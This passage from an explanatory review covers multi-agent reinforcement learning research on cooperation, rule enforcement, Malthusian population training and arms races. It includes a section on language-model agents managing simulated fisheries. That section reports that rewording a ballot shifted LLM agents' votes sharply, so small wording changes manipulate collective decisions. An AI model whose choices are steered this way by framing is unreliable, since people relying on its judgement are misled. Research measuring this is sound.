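A 2003 model by Robert Boyd and colleagues relies on the fact that cooperating lowers a person's payoff every time, while punishing lowers it only when somebody breaks the rule. Once nearly everyone complies, punishers are barely worse off than anyone else. Leibo and colleagues reply that this leaves out the effort of monitoring. Farmers can easily see what a neighbour has done with a field, but a guard on a lake has to be there every week whether or not anyone overfishes. They accept that punishment can take little effort in some settings, and an experiment with people supports this. Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, in *Civic Engagement as a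 Second-Order Public Good*, let participants contribute to a scheme that would penalise free riders, and participants kept contributing at high levels when this cost little compared with the benefits of the public good.

Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles proposed another solution in 2010, in which people punish together so that nobody carries the whole burden. The reply is that coordinating is also a burden, as it was in the communities Ostrom studied, and that the model leaves it out. That burden creates a dilemma only if members can benefit from the arrangement while others carry it. In *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game* (2016), Ozono, Jin and colleagues tested an arrangement where this could happen. Followers chose whether to pay into a fund that one leader could spend on punishing any of them. The followers no longer had to punish anyone themselves,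 but each could still leave it to the others to support the leader.

The third idea, from Karthik Panchanathan and Boyd in 2004, links reputations across tasks. People who fail to contribute to the group lose their good name, and others then refuse to help them in unrelated dealings. Refusing to help saves effort, so the punishers lose nothing by it. Leibo and colleagues answer that somebody must now keep track of reputations and pass them on, and that cheats will look for ways to inflate their own. This is their most convincing reply, because spotting a false reputation takes different skills from counting fish. A group that solved the first problem this way would therefore have something new to learn.

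These replies show that each escape can fail, but not that every solution must produce a new dilemma. Leibo and colleagues list as open questions whether this property can be formalised and which experiments could refute it. The general law is therefore a conjecture, and the roster example suggests it is false without some condition on costs. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* lists many models in which one mechanism, such as competition between groups, reputation or voluntary participation, solves both the original dilemma and the enforcement problem.

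The claim is more plausible as a tendency, especially where monitoring is expensive. Even so, getting agents to enforce cooperation may be easier than getting them to cooperate. In *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, Heckathorn (1989) found that second-order cooperation was surprisingly robust compared with first-order cooperation. He concluded that hypocrisy may play a crucial part in starting collective action. For example, a fisher who overfishes while pressing everyone else to stop still supplies some enforcement.

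An autocurriculum also requires more than a series of dilemmas. If each new job is a smaller version of the last, the members soon have little left to learn. Checking the roster, for example, is a smaller version of guarding the lake.

### Envy, guilt and fines

Agents that care only about their own rewards may never learn to punish on the group's behalf. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, therefore gave some agents an aversion to unequal outcomes. They borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had used to explain how people behave in laboratory games. For agent $i$, with payoff $r_i$, it is

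$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i B_i - \beta_i A_i$$

$B_i$ is the average distance by which the agent is behind the others, and $A_i$ is the average distance by which it is ahead. Both averages include all the other agents, so a rival counts as zero in $B_i$ if it is not ahead and as zero in $A_i$ if it is not behind. The weight $\alpha_i$ works like envy and $\beta_i$ like guilt. The results were strongest with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. In a group of five, an envious agent that is 4 apples behind one rival and level with the rest loses 5 units of utility. A guilty agent that is 4 apples ahead of everyone loses 0.2 units.

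Agents pick apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would say little about who is doing better. Hughes and colleagues compared running totals instead, in which older rewards gradually fade:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here $r_j^t$ is agent $j$'s reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda$ helps set how quickly past rewards lose weight. Each agent could see everyone's total. The deduction recurs at every step while the gap lasts, so the deductions can add up even with a weight as small as 0.05.

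Five agents played each of two games, Harvest and Cleanup. Harvest is a version of the commons game. In Cleanup, the apples grow in a field whose water supply fills with waste. Apples appear more slowly as waste builds up, and above a certain level none appear. Each episode starts just above that level, so somebody must leave the field and clean the water before anyone can eat. In both games, agents could fire a beam that reduced the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. This beam replaced the time-out beam of 2017, so a hit no longer kept its target from harvesting.

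| | Guilty agents | Envious agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large improvement | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement | Large improvement, even with one envious agent |

Guilt worked in Cleanup because the quickest way for an agent to relieve it is to clean, which makes more apples appear for the others to eat. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. Envy failed there because fining a free rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, the agents had to learn to leave apples alone, and guilt was a poor guide because it depended on an arrangement of apples that kept changing. An envious agent, however, had a reason to fine whoever was picking fastest, and the fine arrived at the moment of overharvesting.

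The benefit of inequity aversion disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup or the envy signal in Harvest. They concluded that inequity aversion works as an early warning. An agent struggles to connect an apple it picks now with an empty orchard hundreds of steps later, but it can easily learn from an immediate penalty.

Both remedies had drawbacks. In Harvest, the orchard lasted longer, but the group lost a huge amount of its reward to fines. Guilt in Cleanup avoided this loss, but it worked only when most of the group had it, because selfish agents could exploit those that did.

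Leibo and colleagues describe the policing in Harvest as an institution that emerged at the group level. The agents did work out for themselves whom to fine and when. But when only one agent is envious, it bears the whole burden of policing while the other four share the benefit, which is second-order free riding. The arrangement survives because training can change what the agent does but not how envious it is. If envy could also change, an agent without it would avoid the burden of fining others and still benefit from the fuller orchard. Hughes and colleagues left open whether inequity aversion would appear in agents whose preferences evolve.

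### Learning to enforce a rule

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment on how agents learned to enforce a rule they were given. Eight agents at a time foraged for berries of many colours, each worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, and a hundred steps after eating it, an agent got only 1 point from each further berry. Because the harm was delayed, agents without a rule never learned which berry to avoid.

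In a second version of the game, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one was marked by a change of colour that the other agents could see but it could not. If an agent fired a punishing beam at an unmarked agent, it lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the target was marked, it still lost 35, but the agent that fired gained a net 15. A third version added a "silly rule", which also marked agents for eating a certain harmless berry.

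The agents learned in a regular order. At first they fired more or less at random, but they soon stopped hitting unmarked agents, since this only lost them points. Then they got better at catching marked ones. They started avoiding the taboo berries only after that. Until the others could aim, an agent could break the rule fairly safely, so it had little reason to learn which berries were forbidden. As enforcement improved, eating those berries became riskier. By learning to punish, the agents had created a challenge for one another, and they responded by learning to comply. Once most agents complied, punishers had fewer targets, and punishment declined.

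The silly rule helped agents avoid the poison. It led to more violations early on, which gave agents more practice at punishing. Punishing takes the same skills whichever berry the offender ate, whereas agents have to learn compliance separately for each berry. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, a 2021 manuscript of the study, tests this explanation by comparing separate populations. Populations that punished more in early training later spent less time poisoned. The correlation was −0.79 across 15 populations with one taboo and −0.5 across 15 with two, though the second figure could be due to chance.

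The extra rule raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, since punishing even a marked agent was a net loss of 20 points for the group. An earlier preprint, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (2020), also varied the setting. The rule's advantage tended to be larger with more players, more kinds of berry or a slower poison, though it did not rise steadily with any of them.

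This is good evidence that enforcement and compliance are separate skills, and that agents can learn one because other agents have learned the other. It does not bear on the second-order free-rider problem, because an agent earns 15 points for punishing an offender and misses out on them if it leaves the punishing to others. Köster and colleagues say that these points can represent either an inner satisfaction or an outside reward, but the experiment does not show where either would come from. The game contains no dilemma over a shared resource, because berries are plentiful and the poison harms only the agent that eats it. The designers also chose the rules, which the 2020 preprint calls a clear limitation.

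Neither experiment, then, shows agents encountering a second-order dilemma and resolving it. An experiment that did would need punishing to lower the punisher's own reward on balance, so that enforcement appears and then declines as agents leave it to one another. The agents would then have to find a new arrangement that restores enforcement, without the designers changing any rewards.

### Rivals and relatives

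Competition with other groups may help a group solve its enforcement problem. Leibo and colleagues argue that such competition tends to align the interests of a group's members. In the lake example, suppose that a rival village takes over part of the lake whenever the fish run low, and that each member therefore loses another 0.6 for every unguarded week. A guard then gives up 1 and gets back 1.1, so guarding is worthwhile.

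Leibo and colleagues' main example is the social insects. Colonies of the same species compete, and those that keep their workers cooperating, for instance by leaving reproduction to a few members, tend to win. This kind of competition continues the sequence of challenges at the level of groups, because the two villages now have a dispute over the lake. It may also stop sustaining cooperation if members can leave for a more successful group. Leibo and colleagues ask what would happen in that case but do not answer.

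They also describe a longer process in human evolution, the self-domestication loop, which builds on work by the anthropologist Richard Wrangham. As a population grows, people who break its norms have more chances to live off others' efforts. One violation is hot-tempered aggression, especially by young men. Small societies have often punished it by killing the offender, so over many generations aggressive people left fewer descendants. People became more tolerant of strangers, which gave them more opportunities to develop better communication and eventually language. Language made it easier to organise punishment, and gossip helped people decide who deserved it. Better institutions could then support larger groups, and the loop would start again.

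Leibo and colleagues suggest that this loop could add institutions indefinitely. The idea is appealing because inheritance would preserve each gain, so a lapse in enforcement would not undo the change in temperament. But it is a hypothesis about the distant past, with several steps that are hard to test separately. Leibo and colleagues also leave open how to set up such a loop in a simulation.

Relatives have a different reason to cooperate. In evolutionary biology, an organism's inclusive fitness counts the success of its kin as well as its own, because they carry some of the same genes. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, turned this idea into a reward for learning agents. Each agent has a list of abstract genes, and $h_{ij}$ is the share of positions at which the lists of agents $i$ and $j$ match. The agent's reward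 is

$$r_i^* = r_i + \sum_{j \neq i} h_{ij}\, r_j$$

Suppose that helping lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. If the two share three of their four genes, the partner's gain counts as 1.5, so helping has a net value of 0.5. If they share only one, the gain counts as 0.5 and helping is a net loss. In general, helping is worthwhile when the partner's gain times the relatedness (here, the fraction of genes shared) exceeds the helper's loss, which biologists call Hamilton's rule.

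The first experiment had 64 agents, one for each possible combination of six genes with two variants each. Every agent played a Prisoner's Dilemma against every other and could learn a separate response to each. Agents began to cooperate at about the level of genetic similarity that Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the shared rewards, they all defected. In the second experiment, each agent had to treat all others alike, and agents with the same genes lived in the same community. They cooperated more when fewer of their connections were to agents outside their community.

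The first result is close to a check of the arithmetic, because the reward formula already contains Hamilton's rule. The second is more informative, because cooperation there also depended on which other agents each agent happened to meet. Neither produced an autocurriculum. These agents don't need police to protect close relatives, because harming a relative already reduces their own reward.

Rosseau and colleagues expect conflict to return when resources run short and agents must choose between closer and more distant kin. For example, agents of type A might share 60 per cent of their genes with B and with C, while B and C share only 20 per cent with each other. If B and C fight, A could try to mediate, or side with one to make sure at least one relative survives. The researchers plan to look for such behaviour in a large game world where agents forage, fight and reproduce. *Toward Evolutionary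 Autocurricula*, a 2022 workshop abstract for the same project, announced a similar plan, and the 2025 paper still describes the experiment as future work.

### Language models on a shared fishery

The agents discussed so far learn by trial and error but cannot discuss or write rules. Agents built from large language models can do both, and researchers have put them in charge of simulated fisheries. In these tests, however, the models usually do not learn the way the other agents do. A model reads the rules, remembers earlier rounds and reasons about its next move, but its policy stays the same. If the fish die out, the next run begins with the same model and no memory of the collapse. One agent's choices can still create a challenge for the others within a run, but skills do not build up across runs.

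*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test, GovSim. Five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what the others caught, and then talk. The remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. Starting from a full lake, the five can take 10 tons each per month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses. Two other versions use pasture or clean river water instead of fish.

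Most of the 15 models never kept a resource going for the full 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, managed it in 53 per cent of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47 per cent. Communication reduced overuse by 21 per cent. Piatti and colleagues trace most of the failures to poor foresight. The models did much better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that each agent's prompt also stated the largest catch that everyone could take without shrinking next month's stock, so the agents received the crucial calculation along with the moral principle.

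Piatti and colleagues also tested whether an established group could cope with a new problem from within. Four copies of GPT-4o had three months to settle into a pattern before a newcomer joined with instructions to care only about its own profit. The share of runs that survived fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In one successful run, the newcomer began with a very large catch, and the others persuaded it to take less without punishing it.

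Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in an extended version of the fishery. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round and starved if neither its catch nor its savings could cover them. The agents could write binding laws as short computer programs, preview their effects and pass them by majority vote. A law could limit catches, fine offenders, move money between agents or expel a member.

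The next table gives the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Each figure comes from 40 runs. Five agents together needed 35 units per round.

| | Ample fish (50 per round) | No slack (falls to 32.5) | Shortage (falls to 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No laws | 52.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Laws | 75.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, though the improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the shortage, the lake could not feed all five for long, and laws made almost no difference. Most of the models were small or mid-sized, so stronger ones might do better. Even with these models, extended reasoning raised survival in the shortage from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent.

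The agents proposed laws that could have saved most of the group, but they voted them down. Across all three settings, they proposed 2,171 laws. Limits on catches passed 35 per cent of the time. Laws whose preview named a member for expulsion were the second most common proposal, but they passed only 1.6 per cent of the time. When one agent could pass laws without a vote, every expulsion went through, yet only 15 per cent of groups survived without starvation. A shared fund of 100 units helped more, raising the figure to 27.5 per cent, and in 10 of the 11 successful runs all five members were still there at the end.

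Here, making rules did shift the conflict, from how much to catch to who should bear the burden of a law. That shift resembles the sequence Leibo and colleagues describe more closely than anything in the trial-and-error experiments does. But it is not the second-order free-rider problem, because the program enforced every law automatically and nobody had to contribute to enforcement. *Avalon-M1*, the model trained on collective rewards, shows that a language model's behaviour on a commons can be tested over the course of training. Rehm's agents had no such training, so when a group failed to pass a law in time, the next group could not learn from that failure.

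The votes also depended on how a law was presented. Rehm took one expulsion law from a run and had the models vote on it again in different forms. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview showed that a named member would have to leave at once, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap, even though most of them described the expulsion in their own words. In another test, adding a single sentence could raise the share of agents voting for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. Rewording a ballot could therefore lead a group of such agents to adopt a different institution, even if the fish and the payoffs stayed the same.

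## What happens when success brings more competitors?

The commons game had a fixed number of players, so the orchard's recovery attracted no newcomers. In 2019, Leibo and colleagues tried a training method in which success attracts competitors. If a group of agents does well in one place, more of its members appear there in later episodes, and the crowding can make the behaviour that brought success stop working. They named the method Malthusian reinforcement learning after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that rising incomes lead to growing populations. In one small game, agents trained this way escaped a trap that lone learners stayed stuck in, and in another, separate groups learned to specialise in different foods. Researchers have since reused parts of the idea, but rarely the link between success and population size.

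### Species and islands

The method runs many copies of a game in parallel. Each copy is called an island, and the full set is called an archipelago. Every individual belongs to a species, and all members of a species share one neural network, whichever island they are on. Each network learns only from its own species' experience.

Training has a fast timescale and a slow one. On the fast timescale, individuals play through an episode step by step, and their experience trains the networks. On the slow timescale, which advances once per episode, each species changes how it spreads its members over the islands. It keeps a weight $w_i$ for every island $i$ and turns the weights into shares with a softmax function:

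$$\mu(i) = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}$$

The shares are always positive and add up to 1. Before each episode, the program randomly assigns each member to an island, using these shares as the probabilities, so the number of members on each island varies a little around the expected number.

Real populations can grow exponentially until something stops them, but simulating that growth would soon exhaust a laboratory's computers. Leibo and colleagues therefore fixed the total size of each species. A species' numbers can rise on one island only if they fall on another, so the process is closer to migration than to growth.

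After an episode, the program calculates $\phi_i$, the average return of the species' members on island $i$, and updates the weights:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha \sum_i \nabla_w\, \mu(i)\,\bigl(\phi_i - \eta \log \mu(i)\bigr)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\nabla_w\, \mu(i)$ is the direction of weight change that raises island $i$'s share fastest. The entropy bonus, $-\eta \log \mu(i)$, is largest for islands with few members, so each species keeps some members even on islands where it does badly. Leibo and colleagues describe the matching objective as a loss to minimise, but their formula moves members toward higher returns, as the method requires.

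### One update, worked through

For a single island $j$, the update simplifies to

$$\Delta w_j = \alpha\, \mu(j)\,\bigl(g_j - \bar g\bigr), \qquad g_i = \phi_i - \eta \log \mu(i)$$

where $\bar g$ is the average of $g$ over the islands, weighted by their shares. An island gains weight if it does better than this average.

Take a species of 240 individuals on two islands, with both weights at 0 and so equal shares. The average return is 10 on the first island and 6 on the second, and the step size is 0.1. Because the shares are equal, the entropy terms cancel, and the average to beat is 8. The first island's weight changes by 0.1 × 0.5 × (10 − 8) = 0.1, and the second's by −0.1. The first island's share becomes

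$$\frac{e^{0.1}}{e^{0.1} + e^{-0.1}} \approx 0.55$$

In the next episode, about 132 individuals play on the first island and 108 on the second.

Suppose the return of 10 came from food near the starting point, which supplies 1,200 units per episode, shared equally among all individuals. With 120 individuals, each gets 10. With 132, each gets about 9.1. A patch farther away that would bring a visitor 9.5 was the worse choice before the newcomers came, but is now the better one. By adding competitors, the species' success has changed the best policy and created a new challenge, even though the map is the same.

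Individuals keep moving until $g$ is the same on every island. For two islands, that means

$$\phi_1 - \phi_2 = \eta \log \frac{\mu(1)}{\mu(2)}$$

Without the entropy bonus ($\eta = 0$), the flow would stop only when both islands gave the same return, much as boats in Gordon's fishery kept arriving until nobody made a profit. With $\eta = 1.5$, a value used in the experiments, about 94 per cent of the species would end up on the better island if its return stayed 4 higher than the other's despite crowding.

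The experiments used step sizes far smaller than 0.1: 0.0001 in two of the three set-ups and 0.0000001 in the other. At 0.0001, the update above would raise the first island's share from 50 to only 50.005 per cent, and reaching 55 per cent would take about a thousand such updates. Returns in the actual games could be much larger than 10, which would make the shares change faster, but the small steps presumably gave the networks time to adapt to one level of crowding before the next.

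### Clamity: a trap for lone learners

Leibo and colleagues designed the game Clamity to test whether crowding can push agents to explore. Each player is a clam larva on a grid of 36 by 60 squares. It can swim freely until it chooses to settle, and then it can't move again. A shell then grows around it and filters food from the water, and a larger shell collects more food. Nutrient patches lie some distance from the start, and a clam that settles at one gets a much larger reward.

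A lone learner has a strong incentive to settle at once. An episode lasts 250 steps, so a larva that settles in open water at step 20 collects food for 230 steps, and it would have done slightly better with each step earlier it settled. Following its rewards therefore leads it to settle on the first step. The patches are more than 10 steps away, and a larva sees only 7 squares in each direction, so to find one it would have to swim in one direction for several steps with nothing new in view.

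Ordinary reinforcement learning never escaped this trap, even with 32 single-agent games running in parallel. Leibo and colleagues then added a curiosity reward for situations that the agent predicted badly. The curious agents occasionally found the patches, mostly early in training, but too rarely to show in a smoothed plot of their rewards. Open water looks much the same from one step to the next, which may be why the curiosity reward so rarely led them across it.

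Crowding changes the incentives because a clam whose shell touches another's filters no food. All the larvae start close together in the middle of the map. If they all settle at once, many get nothing, so a larva does better by swimming a few steps clear of the others. As more larvae do this, the free space lies farther out, until some of them reach the patches. At each stage, a larva only has to go slightly farther than before to get a larger reward.

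To find out what the agents had learned, the researchers also had one member of each species play alone on a separate island. These solitary games supplied a tiny part of the training, since the species had another 960 members in the archipelago. But training in a crowd also helped the lone clams, which learned to swim straight to a patch and kept doing so from then on.

Leibo and colleagues also tested whether the population had to change size. In most runs, the number of individuals on the best islands levelled off at around 32, so they trained agents in a fixed population of 32. These agents found the patches too, though apparently less consistently, and they later forgot what they had learned and went back to settling immediately. A large enough crowd is therefore sufficient for agents to reach the better policy. Letting the population change size seems to have helped them keep it, and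 also produced a suitable crowd size that a designer would otherwise have had to guess.

However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of linking population size to success. The fixed population lived on a single island, while the others were spread over an archipelago where the size of each group varied from episode to episode. Practising in groups of different sizes might by itself protect agents from forgetting. A control in which group sizes varied at random would separate the two explanations.

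### When crowding leaves learners stuck

In Clamity, every extra step away from the crowd can increase an agent's reward. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, analysed a case where this is not true. Two foragers start at one end of a line of sites, where there is a small reward. Neither knows that a larger reward lies at the other end, and the sites in between are empty. Each forager makes a fixed share of its moves at random (its exploration rate), and two foragers at the same site split the reward.

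Competition makes exploring more attractive. A rival that never leaves the near site halves what the other forager can get there, so the distant reward needs to be only half as large as a lone forager would require to make exploring worthwhile.

Foragers that adjust their exploration rate gradually may never start exploring. If the larger reward is at least two steps away, two foragers that both stay at the near site are in a locally stable state, whatever the sizes of the rewards, because a forager that explores slightly more often loses time at the near site and almost never reaches the larger reward. The same reasoning should apply to a larger crowd, as long as each forager still gets something by staying. Crowding therefore seems to help these learners when behaviours between the old one and the new one are also rewarded, as they are in Clamity.

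Competition can also cause too much exploration. In one of Wolfe and Plotkin's examples, the larger reward was four steps away and worth 2.1 times the smaller one. From 83 per cent of starting points, both foragers ended up exploring, and together they earned only 84 per cent of what they would have if one had stayed behind.

Crowding had a similar effect in a more complex environment. *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) trained agents to survive by finding food and water and by fighting, on maps that held up to 128 of them at a time. When more agents shared a fixed map, they explored more of it. This effect was harder to see on maps that varied at random, because populations of every size explored them well. The researchers also put agents from different training runs together. Those from larger populations consistently outperformed those from smaller ones, although the larger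 populations also contained more species.

Suarez and colleagues conclude that competition is "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself". Rivals give agents a reason to spread out, but the world has to contain something worth finding. The researchers set the maximum population themselves, so their results support the claim that crowding spurs exploration but do not test what happens when agents' success determines population size.

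### Allelopathy: how specialists help each other

A growing population can also let agents divide up the work. In Allelopathy, the second game that Leibo and colleagues designed, plant-eating animals forage in a field with two types of shrub. A seed is less likely to grow if shrubs of the other type are nearby. An animal gets a reward of 1 for the first shrub it eats of a type and more for each further one it eats in a row, up to 250. If it switches to the other type, the reward drops back to 1.

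Animals therefore earn more reward by specialising. If the reward rises by 1 with each consecutive shrub of the same type, an animal that eats ten shrubs of one type earns 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55, while one that alternates between types earns 10. Specialists also help animals that eat the other type. An animal that eats only type A clears away the shrubs that hold back type B, so B-eaters find more food, and B-eaters help A-eaters in the same way.

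The experiment used 960 individuals on 60 islands, an average of 16 per island. They all belonged to a single species in one condition and to four species of 240 members each in the other. The four species earned more, both per individual and in total, and they also did better than populations of fixed size. The fullest islands ended with equally large populations in both conditions, but the four species took longer to reach that size and earned more per individual in the meantime.

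A single species has a harder task because one network has to contain both ways of feeding and a rule for which one each individual should follow. That rule is difficult to apply when individuals can't see what most of the others are doing. With separate networks, a species that happens to eat slightly more of type A at first gets more reward by eating type A again, and its habit gives another species a reason to choose type B. The number of each specialist on each island can then adjust without a designer setting it.

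Leibo and colleagues also tested an unequal version, in which type A is much more common but its reward stops rising at 8, while B's still rises to 250. This is a social dilemma, because B-eaters do far better than A-eaters, yet both benefit from the other's presence. The results were similar. But the main comparison is between one network and four, and population sizes could change in both conditions, so it is better evidence for using separate networks than for letting population sizes depend on success.

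Other experiments have found specialisation in populations whose size does not depend on success. In Neural MMO, a single species tended to follow one long route across the map, whereas eight species spread out into different regions. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026), simple programs competed to predict things such as the weather, traffic and cryptocurrency prices. Conditions kept changing, and in each round only the best performer learned from the result. Li scored specialisation from 0, for a program with no preference among conditions, to 1, for a program devoted to one. The average score was 0.75 when programs received a bonus for working in their preferred conditions and above 0.30 without the bonus, compared with about 0.13 by chance.

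The design accounts for some of this. After each win, a program's recorded preference shifts toward the conditions in which it won, and the score measures that preference. Without a bonus, the preference doesn't affect what the program does, so the score reflects only where it has tended to win. Li also proves that specialisation of this kind disappears as one condition comes to dominate, because the programs then have nothing to divide. Allelopathy likewise has two niches because its designers included two types of shrub.

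### Migration in place of growth

The fixed total population limits how much pressure the Malthusian method can create. Allelopathy always has an average of 16 individuals per island. Crowding can increase on the more successful islands only as others empty, and the increase stops once moving no longer brings a better return. In Clamity, it stopped at around 32. Once a species has mastered the game at that density, its numbers don't rise further and disrupt its policy. The islands also all had the same rules, so migrants, unlike the people who spread out of Africa, never had to adapt to an unfamiliar habitat.

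Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original method, later acknowledged some of these limits. Population pressure prompts agents to look for new behaviour, but the researchers note that this search is bounded because it depends on competition, and that agents often cannot reach cooperative equilibria this way.

Letting populations actually grow and shrink might not solve the problem either. In *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) simulated predators and prey that could breed and die while the predators learned to hunt. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, much as in the Lotka-Volterra model from population biology, where predators multiply when prey are plentiful and then starve after eating too many. Leibo and colleagues cite this result as a warning that populations can oscillate endlessly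 without making progress.

Evolutionary simulations also avoid the fixed total, but they usually drop reinforcement learning. Foragers in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) became greedier when reproduction brought new competitors. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues let populations of more than 60,000 agents evolve through births, deaths and mutation alone.

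### What became of the method

*Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2023), the most direct successor to the Malthusian project, moves the crowding inside a single agent. Its team included three researchers from that project. The paper lists several practical problems with the original method, which works only in games where the number of players can vary and they compete for something limited. Filling an attractive but poor niche can also take many agents, about 30 in the case of Clamity. And an agent that will eventually work alone may learn too much about dealing with rivals.

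In one design, a single agent contains several policies that take turns playing episodes. The policy that played learns from the rewards it received. The others learn from the same episode with every reward replaced by zero, so they come to predict little reward in places that another policy often visits. This steers them away from those places, as competitors in an occupied niche would, even though the game has no other players.

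Sunehag and colleagues tested this in a maze with three kinds of mushroom, where an agent could eat only one per episode. Green mushrooms were easy to find and gave a reward of 0.75 per step during digestion. Blue ones gave 1 and red ones 1.25, but the red ones were hidden in a corner. After ordinary training, all nine policies settled on blue. With the new method, two settled on green, two on blue, and five on red. In a harder task based on artificial chemistry, an ordinary agent never progressed beyond an easy but small reward, while the new agent learned to sustain a more rewarding cycle of reactions.

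Later work also kept the name of Allelopathy, but without its population rule. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) introduced a related game, Allelopathic Harvest, with 24 players in every episode. The game reverses the original incentive. Berries ripen faster when more of them are the same colour, so the players benefit from all planting one colour. A version with 16 players is part of the test suite described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), and *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) used another version to study fairness between groups.

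Researchers who change the number of agents during training have mostly done so without tying it to the agents' success. Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, started with a few agents and doubled the number at each stage by copying the existing ones. They trained several groups in parallel and kept those that adapted best to the larger population. This worked better than training a large population from the start, but the population grew on a schedule regardless of how well the agents did. *Agentic Hives* (2026) links growth to success in a mathematical model with no fixed total number of agents. A family of agents grows at a rate proportional to its size and to the value that one more member would add after costs, and it shrinks when that value is negative.

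*Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Precup and Perkins, 2026) lets agents decide whether to add others. In its version of a hunting game, catching a prey takes two predators, and any predator can create another, up to a fixed limit, but incurs a penalty for doing so. The teams learned to adjust their size to the task. These agents learn to add others when that would help, whereas in the Malthusian method newcomers arrive whether or not the existing agents would benefit. Sharma and colleagues point out that agents could create too many others and deplete a fixed resource, or reduce everyone's share of the reward. Agents in these games cannot remove members, so a team that grows too large stays too large until the episode ends.

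## How do arms races between teams produce new skills?

Opponents can keep creating challenges for one another even if their numbers never change. In Clamity, the pressure to explore came from crowding and levelled off when the population did. In an arms race, the pressure comes from what the other side has learned, so it can continue as long as each side can answer the other's latest improvement. The best-known example in reinforcement learning is the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). The two teams went through six stages of strategy, with hiders learning to build forts and seekers learning to climb into them, although no agent was rewarded for touching an object. The race took hundreds of millions of games and depended on a varied world, and the researchers doubt that it would go beyond the sixth stage.

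### Arms races in nature

*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) describes how an adaptation in one lineage can change the selection pressure on another, which then evolves a counter-adaptation. If this happens in both directions, it may lead to runaway escalation.

One side may have more to lose than the other. In one of Aesop's fables, the rabbit outruns the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. Dawkins and Krebs call this the life-dinner principle. A slow rabbit dies, while a slow fox can try again, so selection for speed is stronger in rabbits and they may evolve faster.

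Arms races are most likely between opponents with different roles, such as a cuckoo and the bird whose nest it uses, or between members of one species, such as males competing for mates. Dawkins and Krebs doubt that symmetric races between species matter much, because species that compete for the same thing tend to diverge. The plant-eaters in Allelopathy diverged in this way when they specialised in different shrubs.

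Dawkins and Krebs also list four ways a race can end. One side may drive the other to extinction, or reach an optimum that prevents the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a local optimum, as flowers and bees perhaps have. Or the race may cycle without reaching a stable end.

Researchers had simulated such races long before hide-and-seek. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and control systems of virtual creatures that competed in pairs for control of a cube. Bansal and colleagues (2018) trained simulated bodies to wrestle and play other contact games. According to *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), those agents learned to run, block, tackle and kick. Around the same time, a DeepMind team trained agents to reach a human level at Capture the Flag, a video game in which teams raid each other's bases. Hide-and-seek added loose objects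 that either team could use as tools.

### The game

The game puts one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated physical world. Rooms and walls divide the floor, and boxes and ramps are scattered around. Agents can move, grab and drag nearby objects, and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

An episode of hide-and-seek lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 steps (40 per cent), nobody receives a reward and the seekers can't move, so the hiders have time to run away or move objects around. After that, each hider gets +1 on every step when all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Both sides therefore have equal stakes, whereas a rabbit chased by a fox could lose its life and the fox only a meal.

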